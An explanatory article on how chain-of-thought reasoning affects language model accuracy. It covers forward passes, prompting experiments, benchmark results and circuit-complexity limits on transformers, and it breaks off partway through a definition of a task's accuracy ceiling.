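# Step-by-step reasoning and accuracy in large language models

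## How a language model answers, with and without written steps

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it can answer immediately or first write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. On many problems, especially in mathematics, models answer far more accurately with a chain of thought, but it makes little difference on questions that mostly ask for a remembered fact. Since late 2024, AI companies have trained their leading models to write long chains without being asked, sometimes thousands of words, before the reply that the user sees. How much the written steps contribute is a separate question from whether the model gets its answer from them. Both questions depend on how a model produces text.

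### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

Language models work on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. The models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Models differ in how they split numbers. Meta's early LLaMA models split every number into single digits, according to *Tokenization counts* (2024), whereas GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a separate token for each number of one, two or three digits. *IGC* (2025) found that the later Llama 3.1 8B groups digits in threes from the left, so 133 is one token and 1071 is two, 107 and then 1.

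The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of layers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe this usual design, the transformer, in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's list separately. Both parts add their results to the list. After the final layer, the model converts the list at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software then picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to those probabilities. One run through the stack is called a forward pass, and it produces one new token.

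That token joins the end of the text, and the longer text becomes the input to the next pass. If TF stands for one forward pass that picks the likeliest token, and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the tokens of the question, the reply begins like this:

*x*ₙ₊₁ = TF(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)

*x*ₙ₊₂ = TF(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, *x*ₙ₊₁)

The loop runs until the model produces a token that marks the end.

A language model uses the same number of layers for every token it writes, whether the question is about the capital of France or a page of algebra. The largest DeepSeek-V4 model, for example, has 61. Kurtulush (2026) notes in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* that a reply of *m* tokens takes *m* passes through the model. A longer reply therefore uses more computation.

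Writing also lets a model's lower layers use results from its higher ones. Within the stack, information moves up through the layers and forward to later tokens, but never back down. A result that first appears in layer 50 can feed only the layers above it, at that token or at later ones. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that a transformer can get around this only by writing the result down. The written token enters the next pass at the bottom, so all the layers can work on it. However, a token carries little information compared with a layer's internal state. Each layer of the largest DeepSeek-V4 model works on 7,168 numbers per token, while the choice of one token out of 128,000 carries about 17 bits.

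### Seventeen boxes of pens

A warehouse receives 17 boxes of 24 pens. Nine pens are broken, and three shops share the rest equally. How many does each shop get? There are 17 × 24 = 408 pens. Of these, 408 − 9 = 399 work, so each shop gets 399 ÷ 3 = 133.

In a direct answer, the model writes only "133", with no reasoning text before it. If the model treats 133 as a single token, it has to do all of the arithmetic in one forward pass. Some layers have to form a representation of the product, 408, later layers have to subtract 9, and layers after those have to divide by 3. Each operation needs the result of the one before it, and each layer runs only once per pass.

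The model does not have to use the schoolbook method. It could divide first, which makes the multiplication easier: each shop gets 8 pens from every box, so 17 × 8 = 136, and subtracting 3 for the broken pens gives 133. Training may also have left the model with rules of thumb that get the rough size of the answer right and the last digit wrong. The output alone does not show which method the model used. A model that splits numbers into digits gets three passes, for 1, 3 and 3, but the extra passes are of limited help because the model must choose the 1 in the first pass, before it has any written working to read.

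Now let the model write this line:

17 × 24 = 408, 408 − 9 = 399, 399 ÷ 3 = 133

The pass that produces 408 performs only one multiplication. Because 408 is then part of the input, just as if the question had supplied it, the pass that produces 399 only has to subtract. Likewise, the pass that produces 133 only has to divide 399. If 17 × 24 is still too much for one pass, the model can write 340 and 68 first and then add them. The whole line is about 17 tokens, so a model with 61 layers does more than 1,000 layers of work in sequence, compared with 61 for the direct answer.

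The line gives the model both extra passes and stored results. A row of 17 dots would give it just as many passes, but no intermediate result would be fed back into the first layer. But if the model writes 418 by mistake, the later passes read 418, and the final answer will be wrong unless one of them corrects the error.

*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested language models on arithmetic. Models that did not reason first were excellent at addition, but none scored above 60% on multiplication or division by the paper's measure. Models allowed to reason at length did better, though they used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single calculation.

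### Getting a model to write steps

One way to get a model to write out steps is to put a few other word problems, each with its working, before the question about the pens. The model then continues in the same style. Another way is to add an instruction such as "let's think step by step". Both methods change only the input text and leave the model's layers, and everything stored in them, as they were.

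Developers can also change the model itself by training it to write out steps. They first did this by having models imitate worked solutions, a method that Li and colleagues list alongside the two kinds of prompting. Reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, usually learn to write steps through reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, the model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the kinds of text that led to correct answers more likely. This method doesn't require people to write the steps by hand, and the trained model produces them without being asked.

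OpenAI tells developers to expect chains of a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* gives a very short example, in which the model finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The model divides 1071 by 462 and gets a remainder of 147, then divides 462 by 147 and gets a remainder of 21. Dividing 147 by 21 leaves no remainder, so the answer is 21. Each division after the first uses the remainder from the one before, much as the solution to the pen problem depends on the intermediate result 408.

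Many reasoning models have a thinking mode, a setting that turns the separate reasoning text on or off. *HRBench* (2026) defines it more generally, as a control on how many tokens the model may use for reasoning before it answers. To build this switch into Qwen3, Alibaba trained one model on a mixture of replies with reasoning and replies with an empty reasoning section (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). When a user turns thinking off, the software inserts an empty reasoning section at the start of the reply (*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, 2026), and the model has learned to go straight to its response from there. DeepSeek-V4 has three settings, "Non-think", "Think High" and "Think Max", which DeepSeek trained with different length penalties.

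Turning thinking off does not guarantee a direct answer, because the model can still write out its working in the visible reply. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found that models with a thinking switch, even with thinking off, wrote longer replies than an ordinary model without one, and that these replies still contained the reflective phrases typical of reasoning. In DeepSeek's own tests, the standard prompt for mathematics included an instruction to reason step by step, so its "Non-think" scores on those problems are not scores for direct answers. Turning thinking on does not guarantee written reasoning either. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, warns in *Reasoning* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models may write no reasoning at all when a prompt looks easy.

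To test direct answers more strictly, Kurtulush chose models that have no separate reasoning text, told them to answer directly, and on most question sets cut the reply off after 32 tokens. The bare sums of the pen problem would still fit into 32 tokens, so the test depends a good deal on the model following the instruction.

Outsiders cannot make even a crude comparison of answers with and without written steps for the strongest public models of late 2026. Users cannot turn thinking off in Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic, or in GPT-6.2 Astra, according to OpenAI. They can still turn it off in some other current models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4. Anthropic returns at most a summary of the chain of reasoning, written by a different model, and OpenAI does not return the raw reasoning. Researchers who want to remove or edit a chain therefore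 tend to use models that they can download and run themselves.

### Benchmarks and percentage points

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. Five of them recur.

- GSM8K consists of school-level word problems much like the one about the pens, and each takes two to eight steps.
- MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from a larger set of high-school competition mathematics.
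- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a hard competition for school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which fits into a single token in some models.
- MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law.
- GPQA has multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at the level of a graduate student. Most tests use its hardest part, GPQA Diamond.

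MMLU and GPQA offer four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%. On the other three benchmarks, guessing scores close to zero. AIME has only 30 questions a year, so each question changes a model's score by more than three percentage points.

The accuracy gains here are in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. Kurtulush tested Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on GSM8K. It got 23.1% right with direct answers and 91.1% with written steps, a gain of 68 percentage points. A gain of 68 *per cent* would have taken it only to about 39%. On MMLU, written steps raised the same model's score from 74.1% to 78.7%, a gain of 4.6 points.

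The same gain in percentage points removes a larger share of a model's errors when its starting score is higher. The largest DeepSeek-V4 model scored 72.9% on GPQA Diamond in "Non-think" mode and 90.1% in "Think Max". This 17.2-point gain is much smaller than the one on GSM8K, but it means the model made nearly two thirds fewer errors.

### What "necessary" can mean

People who say that written steps are necessary may have any of three questions in mind, and evidence that answers one often does not answer the others.

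Written steps are necessary, in one sense, if no model of a given design could solve the task without them, however it was trained. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use "necessity" in this sense. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, point to proofs that standard transformers that answer immediately cannot solve some simple-looking problems, such as checking whether two points in a network are connected, because one pass can do only a limited number of operations in sequence. Steps are not necessary in this sense for the pen problem, because the numbers are small, the operations are few, and nothing rules out a model that solves it in one pass.

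Testing is the way to find out whether a particular model can answer without written steps. When Qwen-2.5-7B had to answer GSM8K questions directly, it failed on more than three quarters of them. The larger Qwen-2.5-32B got 39.9% of the same questions right under the same conditions. So at least one question in six could be answered without written steps, but not by the smaller model. Such results go out of date as models improve.

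A model that can solve the pen problem in one pass may still write out the sums, so its final answer of 133 may or may not depend on the written 399. An experimenter can test this by changing 408 to 411 in the model's working and letting it continue. If the model continues with 402 and finishes with 134, it is using the altered number. If it still finishes with 133, it either corrected the error or got the answer another way. Whether the text also reflects the model's real reasons, which researchers call its faithfulness, is a separate question.

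The three questions are linked in one direction only. If no model of this design can solve a task in one pass, then a particular model cannot either. If that model reliably gets the task right after writing a chain, the chain must have contributed to the answer. The reverse does not hold, because a model may depend entirely on the 408 it wrote for a sum that a larger model does in a single pass.

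## What asking for steps did to arithmetic scores

In 2021, GPT-3 struggled to add numbers of more than three digits, and large language models did badly on any calculation with several steps. Over the next year, researchers found that these models did far better if they wrote out their working first. Models at the time rarely did this unless asked, so it was easy to compare the same model with and without steps, though this has since become much harder.

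### Scratchpads

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write their working in a "scratchpad". For 29 + 57, the training text added the units first (9 + 7 gives 6, carry 1), then the tens (2 + 5 + 1 gives 8), to reach 86. The researchers put spaces between the digits so that each was a separate token.

The models had between 2 million and 1 billion parameters, the stored numbers that training adjusts. Each model trained on 100,000 sums of numbers with one to eight digits. Above a certain size, the models with a scratchpad learned to add, while those trained only on sums and answers failed even at the largest size. The researchers then tested the models on numbers with nine and ten digits, longer than any in training. The models without a scratchpad failed completely, while larger scratchpad models did better than smaller ones.

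Another possible explanation for the scratchpad models' higher scores was that they had received more information about addition, since they saw every carry during training. To check this, Nye and colleagues took models that had trained with a scratchpad and trained them further to answer directly. The earlier training brought no significant benefit, so the models had to write the steps while answering to benefit from them.

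Scratchpads also helped models evaluate polynomials, such as −7*x*² + 7*x* + 5 at *x* = 1. Accuracy rose from 8.8% to 20.1% for a 137-billion-parameter model given four examples and no special training, and from 31.8% to 50.7% for a smaller model trained on the task.

Results on computer programs were more mixed, because the scratchpad helped only when the model had enough training to write the steps correctly. The model had to predict a program's output, and its scratchpad listed each line as it ran, with the value of every variable. With training material from only 374 problems, the scratchpad model solved 5.1% of the test problems and the direct model solved 10.3%. After the researchers added about 17,000 programs to the training material, the scratchpad model solved 17.3% and the direct model solved 5.1%.

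### Eight worked examples

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed that large models did not need extra training to reason step by step. They put eight example questions before each test question. The standard prompt included only the answer to each example, while the chain-of-thought prompt also included a few sentences of working.

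One test question was about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. After the standard examples, the model answered 27. After the examples that showed the working, it wrote 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, asking for steps raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9%. The previous best was 55%, from a GPT-3 model trained on such problems, with a second model checking its solutions. Asking for steps also raised GPT-3, without that training or checking, from 15.6% to 46.9%, and OpenAI's Codex from 19.7% to 63.1%.

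Asking for steps did not help small models. PaLM 8B fell from 4.9% to 4.1%, and the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 fell from 4.0% to 2.4%. Their chains of reasoning were fluent but illogical, and some never reached an answer. Wei and colleagues concluded that such chains help only in models with around 100 billion parameters, although in their own tests PaLM 62B rose from 9.6% to 29.9%.

That threshold applied to the models of 2022. Qwen-2.5-7B, smaller than PaLM 8B, gained 68 points from writing out steps in Kurtulush's test. By late 2026, models as small as LFM3-1.7B reasoned by default, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design.

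The gain also depended on the number of steps in the problem. On problems with a single operation, PaLM 540B scored 94.1% with or without being asked for steps. On MultiArith, a set of word problems that need several operations, asking for steps raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%.

Wei and colleagues read 50 chains in which another Google model, LaMDA 137B, had reached the right answer, and found the reasoning sound in at least 48. Of 50 chains that led to wrong answers, 46% contained only a small error, such as a miscalculation or a missing step. The other 54% showed a misunderstanding of the problem or were incoherent. Having a program do the calculations in PaLM 540B's chains raised its GSM8K score only from 56.9% to 58.6%, so arithmetic was not the main obstacle for that model either.

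### Equations, dots and answers that come first

A chain of thought contains the equation to be solved, gives the model more forward passes, and may help it use relevant knowledge. Wei and colleagues tested each of these explanations separately by changing what the eight examples contained. The table gives LaMDA 137B's accuracy in per cent. MAWPS is a collection of mostly easy word problems that includes MultiArith. In the last-letters task, the model has to join the final letters of the words in a name, so "Amy Brown" becomes "yn". In the coin task, it has to say whether a coin is still heads up after several people have each either flipped it or left it alone, and guessing scores 50%.

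| What the model wrote | GSM8K | MAWPS | Last letters | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 43.2 | 5.8 | 49.0 |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3 | 57.9 | 77.5 | 99.6 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 50.1 | – | – |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 41.3 | 7.2 | 50.7 |
| Answer, then steps | 6.1 | 43.6 | 0.0 | 50.2 |

Writing only the equation, without the sentences around it, did not improve scores on GSM8K. On MAWPS, it produced about half the gain that full steps did, because the equation for a short problem is easy to read off the question.

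A model that writes only a single equation has to interpret the whole problem at once and then carry out several operations together. LaMDA failed this way on a GSM8K problem in which Mike plays ping-pong for 40 minutes, scoring 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the second 20. It wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6, taking 25% of the minutes instead of the points. It also miscalculated, since the expression equals 9, which happens to be the right answer. When it reasoned in sentences, it first calculated 4 × 1.25 = 5 and then added 4.

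One experiment tested whether extra computation is enough to raise scores by having LaMDA write dots instead of steps, one for each character in the equation. Its scores did not change, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain in this model. The test is limited because an equation is much shorter than a full chain of steps, and LaMDA had not been trained to use dots. It also doesn't show whether newer models can compute while writing filler tokens.

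In the last condition, the examples gave the same working after the answer instead of before it. If the working helped only by reminding the model of relevant knowledge, it should have helped there too. It did not, and on the last-letters task the model got nothing right.

Steps can improve an answer only if the model writes them first, because it generates each token from only the tokens before it. An ordinary model asked for "the answer, then the reasons" therefore answers without using written steps and explains its answer afterward. A reasoning model can put the answer at the top of its reply and still benefit from the steps, because it has already written out its reasoning before replying.

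LaMDA gained only 7.8 points on GSM8K, which would be weak evidence on its own. The last two columns give much clearer evidence. With written steps, the model's accuracy rose from almost zero to 77.5% on one task and from chance level to nearly perfect on the other.

### "Let's think step by step"

The worked examples also turned out to be unnecessary. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) gave a version of GPT-3 only a question and the sentence "Let's think step by step". The model wrote out some working. The researchers then fed the question and the working back in, added "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the first number the model wrote as its answer.

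Asking for steps raised accuracy on MultiArith from 17.7% to 78.7%, and on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. PaLM 540B's score on GSM8K rose from 12.5% to 43.0%. The size of such gains depends a little on how researchers ask for the direct answer. A slightly different wording gave a direct score of 22.7% on MultiArith instead of 17.7%.

The model scored higher with eight examples that included working than with the sentence alone, reaching 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K. When the examples left out the working, it scored only 33.8% and 15.6%, far lower than with the sentence. Most of the improvement therefore came from the steps, not from seeing examples.

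Kojima and colleagues also compared 16 phrases on MultiArith. "Let's think step by step" scored highest, and "First," was close behind at 77.3%. "Let's think" reached 57.5%. Phrases that did not lead the model to write steps made little difference or lowered accuracy. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8%, "Abrakadabra!" 15.5% and "It's a beautiful day" 13.1%.

### Worked examples that are wrong

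If a single sentence brings most of the gain, it is unclear what a model learns from worked examples. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) replaced the reasoning in Wei and colleagues' examples with invalid reasoning. One example asks how many chocolates are left if Leah had 32, her sister had 42 and they ate 35. The proper working is 32 + 42 = 74 and 74 − 35 = 39. The invalid version is 42 − 32 = 10 (how many more the sister had than Leah), 10 + 35 = 45 and 45 − 6 = 39, although nothing in the problem accounts for the 6.

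On 800 GSM8K problems, a version of GPT-3 scored 15.4% when the examples in its prompt showed no working, 48.5% when they showed valid working and 39.5% when they showed invalid working. The paper reports that invalid working kept over 80% of the performance, which compares 39.5% directly with 48.5%. Measured from the 15.4% baseline, invalid working kept about 73% of the gain.

The model did not copy the bad logic: when it got the right answer after invalid examples, its own steps were nearly always sound. This means that the model could already work through such problems, and that the examples mainly prompted it to write out its working and showed what form to use. The result does not mean that a model can reason badly and still do well.

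Other changes to the examples lowered accuracy far more. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the steps into the wrong order, accuracy fell to 23.1%. When they replaced the working with text and numbers unrelated to the example question, it fell to 11.0%, lower than with no working at all. Kojima and colleagues had similarly found that worked examples from a multiple-choice test of common sense brought the model to only 27.0% on MultiArith, compared with 88.2% for examples suited to the task.

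Stronger models depended even less on their examples. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 scored almost the same on GSM8K whether the working in the examples was valid or invalid. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that strong recent models usually did as well or better without examples than with them, even when a program had chosen examples to suit each question. Examples can harm the performance of reasoning models. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that if an example and the new problem share much of their wording, the model may copy intermediate steps or even the conclusion from the example.

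### Chains without a prompt

A model can produce a chain of thought even without examples or an instruction. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) gave the plain question to models trained only to continue text. They started ten replies, one with each of the ten most likely first tokens, and then continued each reply with the most likely token at every step.

One question was about the total price of 16 glasses at $5 each, where every second glass costs 60% of that price. PaLM-2 Large's most likely reply was a direct answer of $60, which is wrong. Several alternative replies also gave 60, but one began "We can calculate", worked through the problem, and reached the correct answer of $64.

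A method that produces ten replies still has to choose one. Wang and Zhou did this by looking at how certain the model was when it wrote the answer itself. For each token of the answer, they took the probability of the likeliest token, *p*₁, and subtracted that of the runner-up, *p*₂:

Δ = average of (*p*₁ − *p*₂) over the tokens of the answer

Δ was 0.029 for the direct answer of $60 and 0.994 for the $64 at the end of the chain. For the first 100 GSM8K questions, 88% of the replies with the highest Δ contained a chain of thought.

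On GSM8K, this method raised PaLM-2 Large's score from 34.8% to 63.2%, close to the 67.8% of a version trained further to follow instructions. Having ten attempts helps, but it does not explain most of the gain. When the researchers drew ten replies at random and took the most common answer, the model reached only 40.6%, because nearly all the replies still began with a direct answer.

The ability to work through school problems was therefore already in the model, probably because its training text included worked solutions. A prompt makes the model more likely to start using that ability. But on complex artificial puzzles, Wang and Zhou found few chains among the alternatives, and worked examples did teach the model how to proceed.

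### Why the instruction now adds little

The famous sentence still helped some models in early 2023, when Hebenstreit et al. (2024) tested it on 198 multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and everyday knowledge for *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models*. They scored agreement with the correct answers on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4's score rose from 0.71 to 0.80, but the average over six models rose only from 0.49 to 0.51.

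Asking for steps no longer raises arithmetic scores much. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested non-reasoning models on GSM8K. When asked for steps, GPT-4.1 went from 86.81% to 86.96%, GPT-4o from 88.63% to 89.08%, and Qwen2.5-14B from 86.58% to 87.72%, while GPT-4.1-mini dropped two points.

These models were already writing out steps under Khan and colleagues' plain prompt, which did not forbid it. When Kurtulush did forbid it, even the larger Qwen-2.5-32B got fewer than half of the GSM8K questions right. Qwen2.5-14B could hardly have scored 86.58% with the plain prompt unless it was writing steps unasked.

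The best-known report on this change is *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), from the Wharton School. The researchers asked each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, 25 times under each of three conditions. They told the model to answer without any explanation or thinking in the "direct" condition, and to think step by step in the "step by step" condition. In the default condition, they gave neither instruction and left the format of the reply open.

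The five non-reasoning models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Asking for steps raised average accuracy by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with the direct prompt. GPT-4o-mini had the smallest gain, 4.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Replies took 35% to 600% longer, or about 5 to 15 seconds.

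Asking for steps often made models less consistent. Meincke and colleagues also counted the questions that a model got right in all 25 attempts. By this measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 10.1 points and GPT-4o did not change significantly, but the other three got worse, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, which fell by 17.2 points. A model's average can rise while this count falls. For example, if a model goes from 5 to 15 correct attempts on a hard question and from 25 to 24 on an easy one, its average improves, but the easy question is no longer counted.

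Meincke and colleagues found that many models wrote some working in the default condition, without being asked. Asking these models to think step by step therefore had little effect, which is why the instruction has lost its value. Telling them to answer directly did change their behaviour, and could lower their accuracy.

The three reasoning models gained even less from the request. Average accuracy rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, and fell by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also lost 13.1 points on the all-25 measure. Replies took 20% to 80% longer, an extra 10 to 20 seconds. The "direct" replies must therefore have taken at least 12 seconds to give a single letter, so the models evidently kept reasoning even though the prompt told them not to think.

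So the Wharton results are good evidence that users need not bother to ask a reasoning model for steps. They are not evidence that the model could do without them. Suppose a model writes steps in a share *p* of its replies when nobody asks, and in a share *q* when somebody does. Its accuracy is *a* with steps and *d* without. If steps are worth about the same on every question, then:

gain from the instruction = (*q* − *p*) × (*a* − *d*)

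For GPT-3 in 2022, *p* was close to zero, so the instruction produced nearly the full gain from writing steps. If a model always writes steps, *p* and *q* are both 1 and the instruction produces no gain, however large *a* − *d* is.

In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, on competition mathematics. It scored 80.9% by default, 80.4% when the prompt also told it to think step by step, and 25.9% when they forced it to leave its reasoning section empty.

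## Why one forward pass is sometimes not enough

GPT-OSS-20B's drop in accuracy when Ma and Hewitt emptied its reasoning section could have two causes. The problems may need more sequential steps than the model's layers can carry out in one pass, in which case no amount of training would let it solve them that way. Or one pass may be enough, but the model never learned in training how to solve them in one. The model's answers alone don't show which cause is responsible, because in both cases it is right with a chain of reasoning and wrong without one. Most of the theory is about the first cause, too few layers.

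### Five cups and a clock

Five cups stand in a row: ABCDE. Cycling positions 1-2-3 moves the cup in position 1 to position 2, the cup in position 2 to position 3, and the cup in position 3 to position 1, so the row becomes CABDE. Cycling positions 3-4-5 in the same way then gives CAEBD. In the opposite order, cycling 3-4-5 first gives ABECD, and then cycling 1-2-3 gives EABCD. Changing the order of the two moves changes where three of the five cups end up.

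A list of 100 such moves is easy to follow if you write down the row after each move, because each new row depends only on the previous row and the next move. Naming the final row straight away is much harder.

Tracking the minute hand of a clock is easier than tracking the cups because the order of the moves doesn't matter. Suppose the moves push the hand forward from the hour by 12, 35 and 40 minutes. The total is 87, so the hand stops at 27 minutes past. A model only needs to count how often each move occurs in the list, and attention can gather such counts from the whole input in a single layer. Counts are not enough for the cups, because the same two moves produce CAEBD in one order and EABCD in the other.

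One can also track the cups by combining moves. Two neighbouring moves make a single rearrangement, which one can work out without knowing where any cup is. Repeatedly merging all the pairs at the same time turns 100 moves into 50, then 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1, which takes seven rounds. A thousand moves take 10 rounds and a million take 20. The number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the list, but a model has the same number of layers for every question, so a model that works this way will fail once the list is long enough. A cleverer method might need only a fixed number of rounds for a list of any length, and whether one exists is a question about circuits.

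### A forward pass as a shallow circuit

In complexity theory, the study of how much work problems take, a circuit is a network of gates. Each gate takes some bits (each 0 or 1) as input and outputs one bit. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Depth determines how long the circuit takes if every gate runs as soon as its inputs are ready.

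TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with the same depth for inputs of every length. The size of the circuits may grow, but no faster than some power of the input length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. A gate may read any number of bits. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, the circuits have majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. With majority gates, these circuits can count, add up a list of numbers, multiply, divide and sort.

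Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that one forward pass of a transformer stays within this class. A layer mostly multiplies, divides, compares and adds up numbers, and circuits of fixed depth can do all of these. A stack of 61 layers has 61 times that depth, which is still fixed. A longer question gives the model more positions to work on in parallel, so it makes the circuit wider but no deeper.

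The proof assumes that each number inside the model has at most about log *n* bits, which is enough to store a position in the input but not the whole input. The proof also covers only a single pass, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that their result does not apply to a model that reads its own earlier output. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview, essentially all known results still place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

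Because pairs of moves can be merged, the cup game belongs to NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose gates each take only two bits but whose depth may grow with the logarithm of *n*. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the game is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, meaning that a fixed-depth circuit for it could be used to build one for every other problem in the class. So if TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes, as most complexity theorists believe, no transformer can output the final row in a single forward pass for lists of every length.

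Five is the smallest number of cups for which this argument works. With four cups, the order of the moves still matters, but the game can be split into a few stages that each require only counting, so a circuit of fixed depth can solve it.

### What written tokens add

Li and colleagues proved that a transformer that writes *T* tokens can compute anything that a circuit with *T* gates can, however deep the circuit is. In their construction, each token is the output of one gate. For example, a circuit might compute "*x*₂ and not *x*₁", where *x*₁ is 0 and *x*₂ is 1. The model first writes the output of the NOT gate, which is 1. In the next pass, attention fetches this 1 and the value of *x*₂, the feed-forward part combines them, and the model writes the answer, which is also 1. As with the written sums in the pen problem, each pass has to do only one step, which here is the work of a single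 gate.

The proof shows that suitable parameters exist. Li and colleagues wrote the circuit's design into the numbers that represent each token's position, and the proof gives no reason to expect that training would produce the same parameters.

A very short chain adds nothing in principle. If the chain consists of ten tokens that are each 0 or 1, there are only 1,024 possible chains, so a wide circuit can try all of them in parallel, check which one the model would have written, and output the answer that follows from it. This works as long as the number of possible chains grows no faster than a power of the input length *n*, so the chain must grow faster than log *n* before it can add anything.

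In their later paper on chains of thought, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that if the chain grows in proportion to the input length *n*, a transformer can do any task that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do by reading the input once. The cup game is such a task, with one state for each arrangement of the row. With about *n*² tokens, a transformer can decide whether a network of one-way streets leads from one place to another. If the chain's length may be any power of *n*, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in a time that grows as some power of the input length. For a question of 1,000 tokens, however, *n*² is a million tokens, and Merrill and Sabharwal think such chains are probably impractical for a large model.

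More tokens keep adding power beyond this point. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that for any reasonable length *r*(*n*) of at least *n*, and any ε above zero,

CoT(*r*(*n*)) ⊊ CoT(*r*(*n*)^(1+ε))

Here CoT(*r*(*n*)) is the set of problems that transformers can solve by writing a number of tokens proportional to *r*(*n*), and the symbol means that the set on the right contains everything in the set on the left and more. For example, some problems that a transformer can solve with *n*^1.01 tokens are impossible for any transformer whose chain grows only in proportion to *n*.

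That theorem relies on no unproved assumption. It implies that some problems require a chain, because a transformer that answers at once can do no more than one that may also write *n* tokens. But the proof rests on a classical theorem about total running time, so it does not show that the cup game is one of these problems. The game takes little total work and is hard only because of the number of rounds.

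### How long the chain has to be

For many tasks, the obvious chain of reasoning steps is about as long as the input. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* whether a much shorter chain would be enough. Their simplest task is parity, deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. The obvious chain gives the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on, with 1 for odd and 0 for even. For the string 1011, the chain is 1, 1, 0, 1, and the last value shows that the number of 1s is odd.

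Amiri and colleagues proved that no chain for parity can be shorter than this by more than a constant factor, in a simplified transformer where each attention head looks at exactly one position at a time. They suppose that a much shorter chain exists. Fixing a small, carefully chosen share of the input bits can restrict all the attention heads, so that each result inside the model depends on only a few of the remaining bits. Fixing those few bits for every token in the chain then determines the whole chain and therefore the answer. Because the chain is short, most of the input bits are still free, yet flipping any one of them should change the answer, so the short chain cannot be correct.

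Amiri and colleagues found similar limits for three other tasks: finding the median of a list, multiplying two numbers, and deciding whether one point in a network leads to another. Multiplying two *N*-digit numbers requires a chain whose length grows at least in proportion to *N*. The schoolbook method takes about *N*² steps, but they constructed a chain of about *N* log *N* steps.

Transformers trained on parity with strings of up to 500 bits still succeeded when the chain contained only every second or third step, but not when it was much sparser. On the median task, models began to fail as soon as the chain skipped every second number. The proofs apply only to the hardest inputs and to the simplified kind of attention. Nobody knows whether other kinds of transformer could learn to solve these tasks with much shorter chains.

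### The ceiling of a task

All these results are about what some transformer could do, given suitable parameters and a chain of a certain length. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, turned the question around: take a model that already exists, remove its chain, and ask how accurate it can still be. They call the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach on a task the ceiling of the task. For questions *x* of length *n* with correct answers *y*(*x*), it is

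ceiling = the highest value of Pr[*C*(*x*) = *y*(*x*)] over all circuits *C* with depth at most *d* and size at most *n*ˢ

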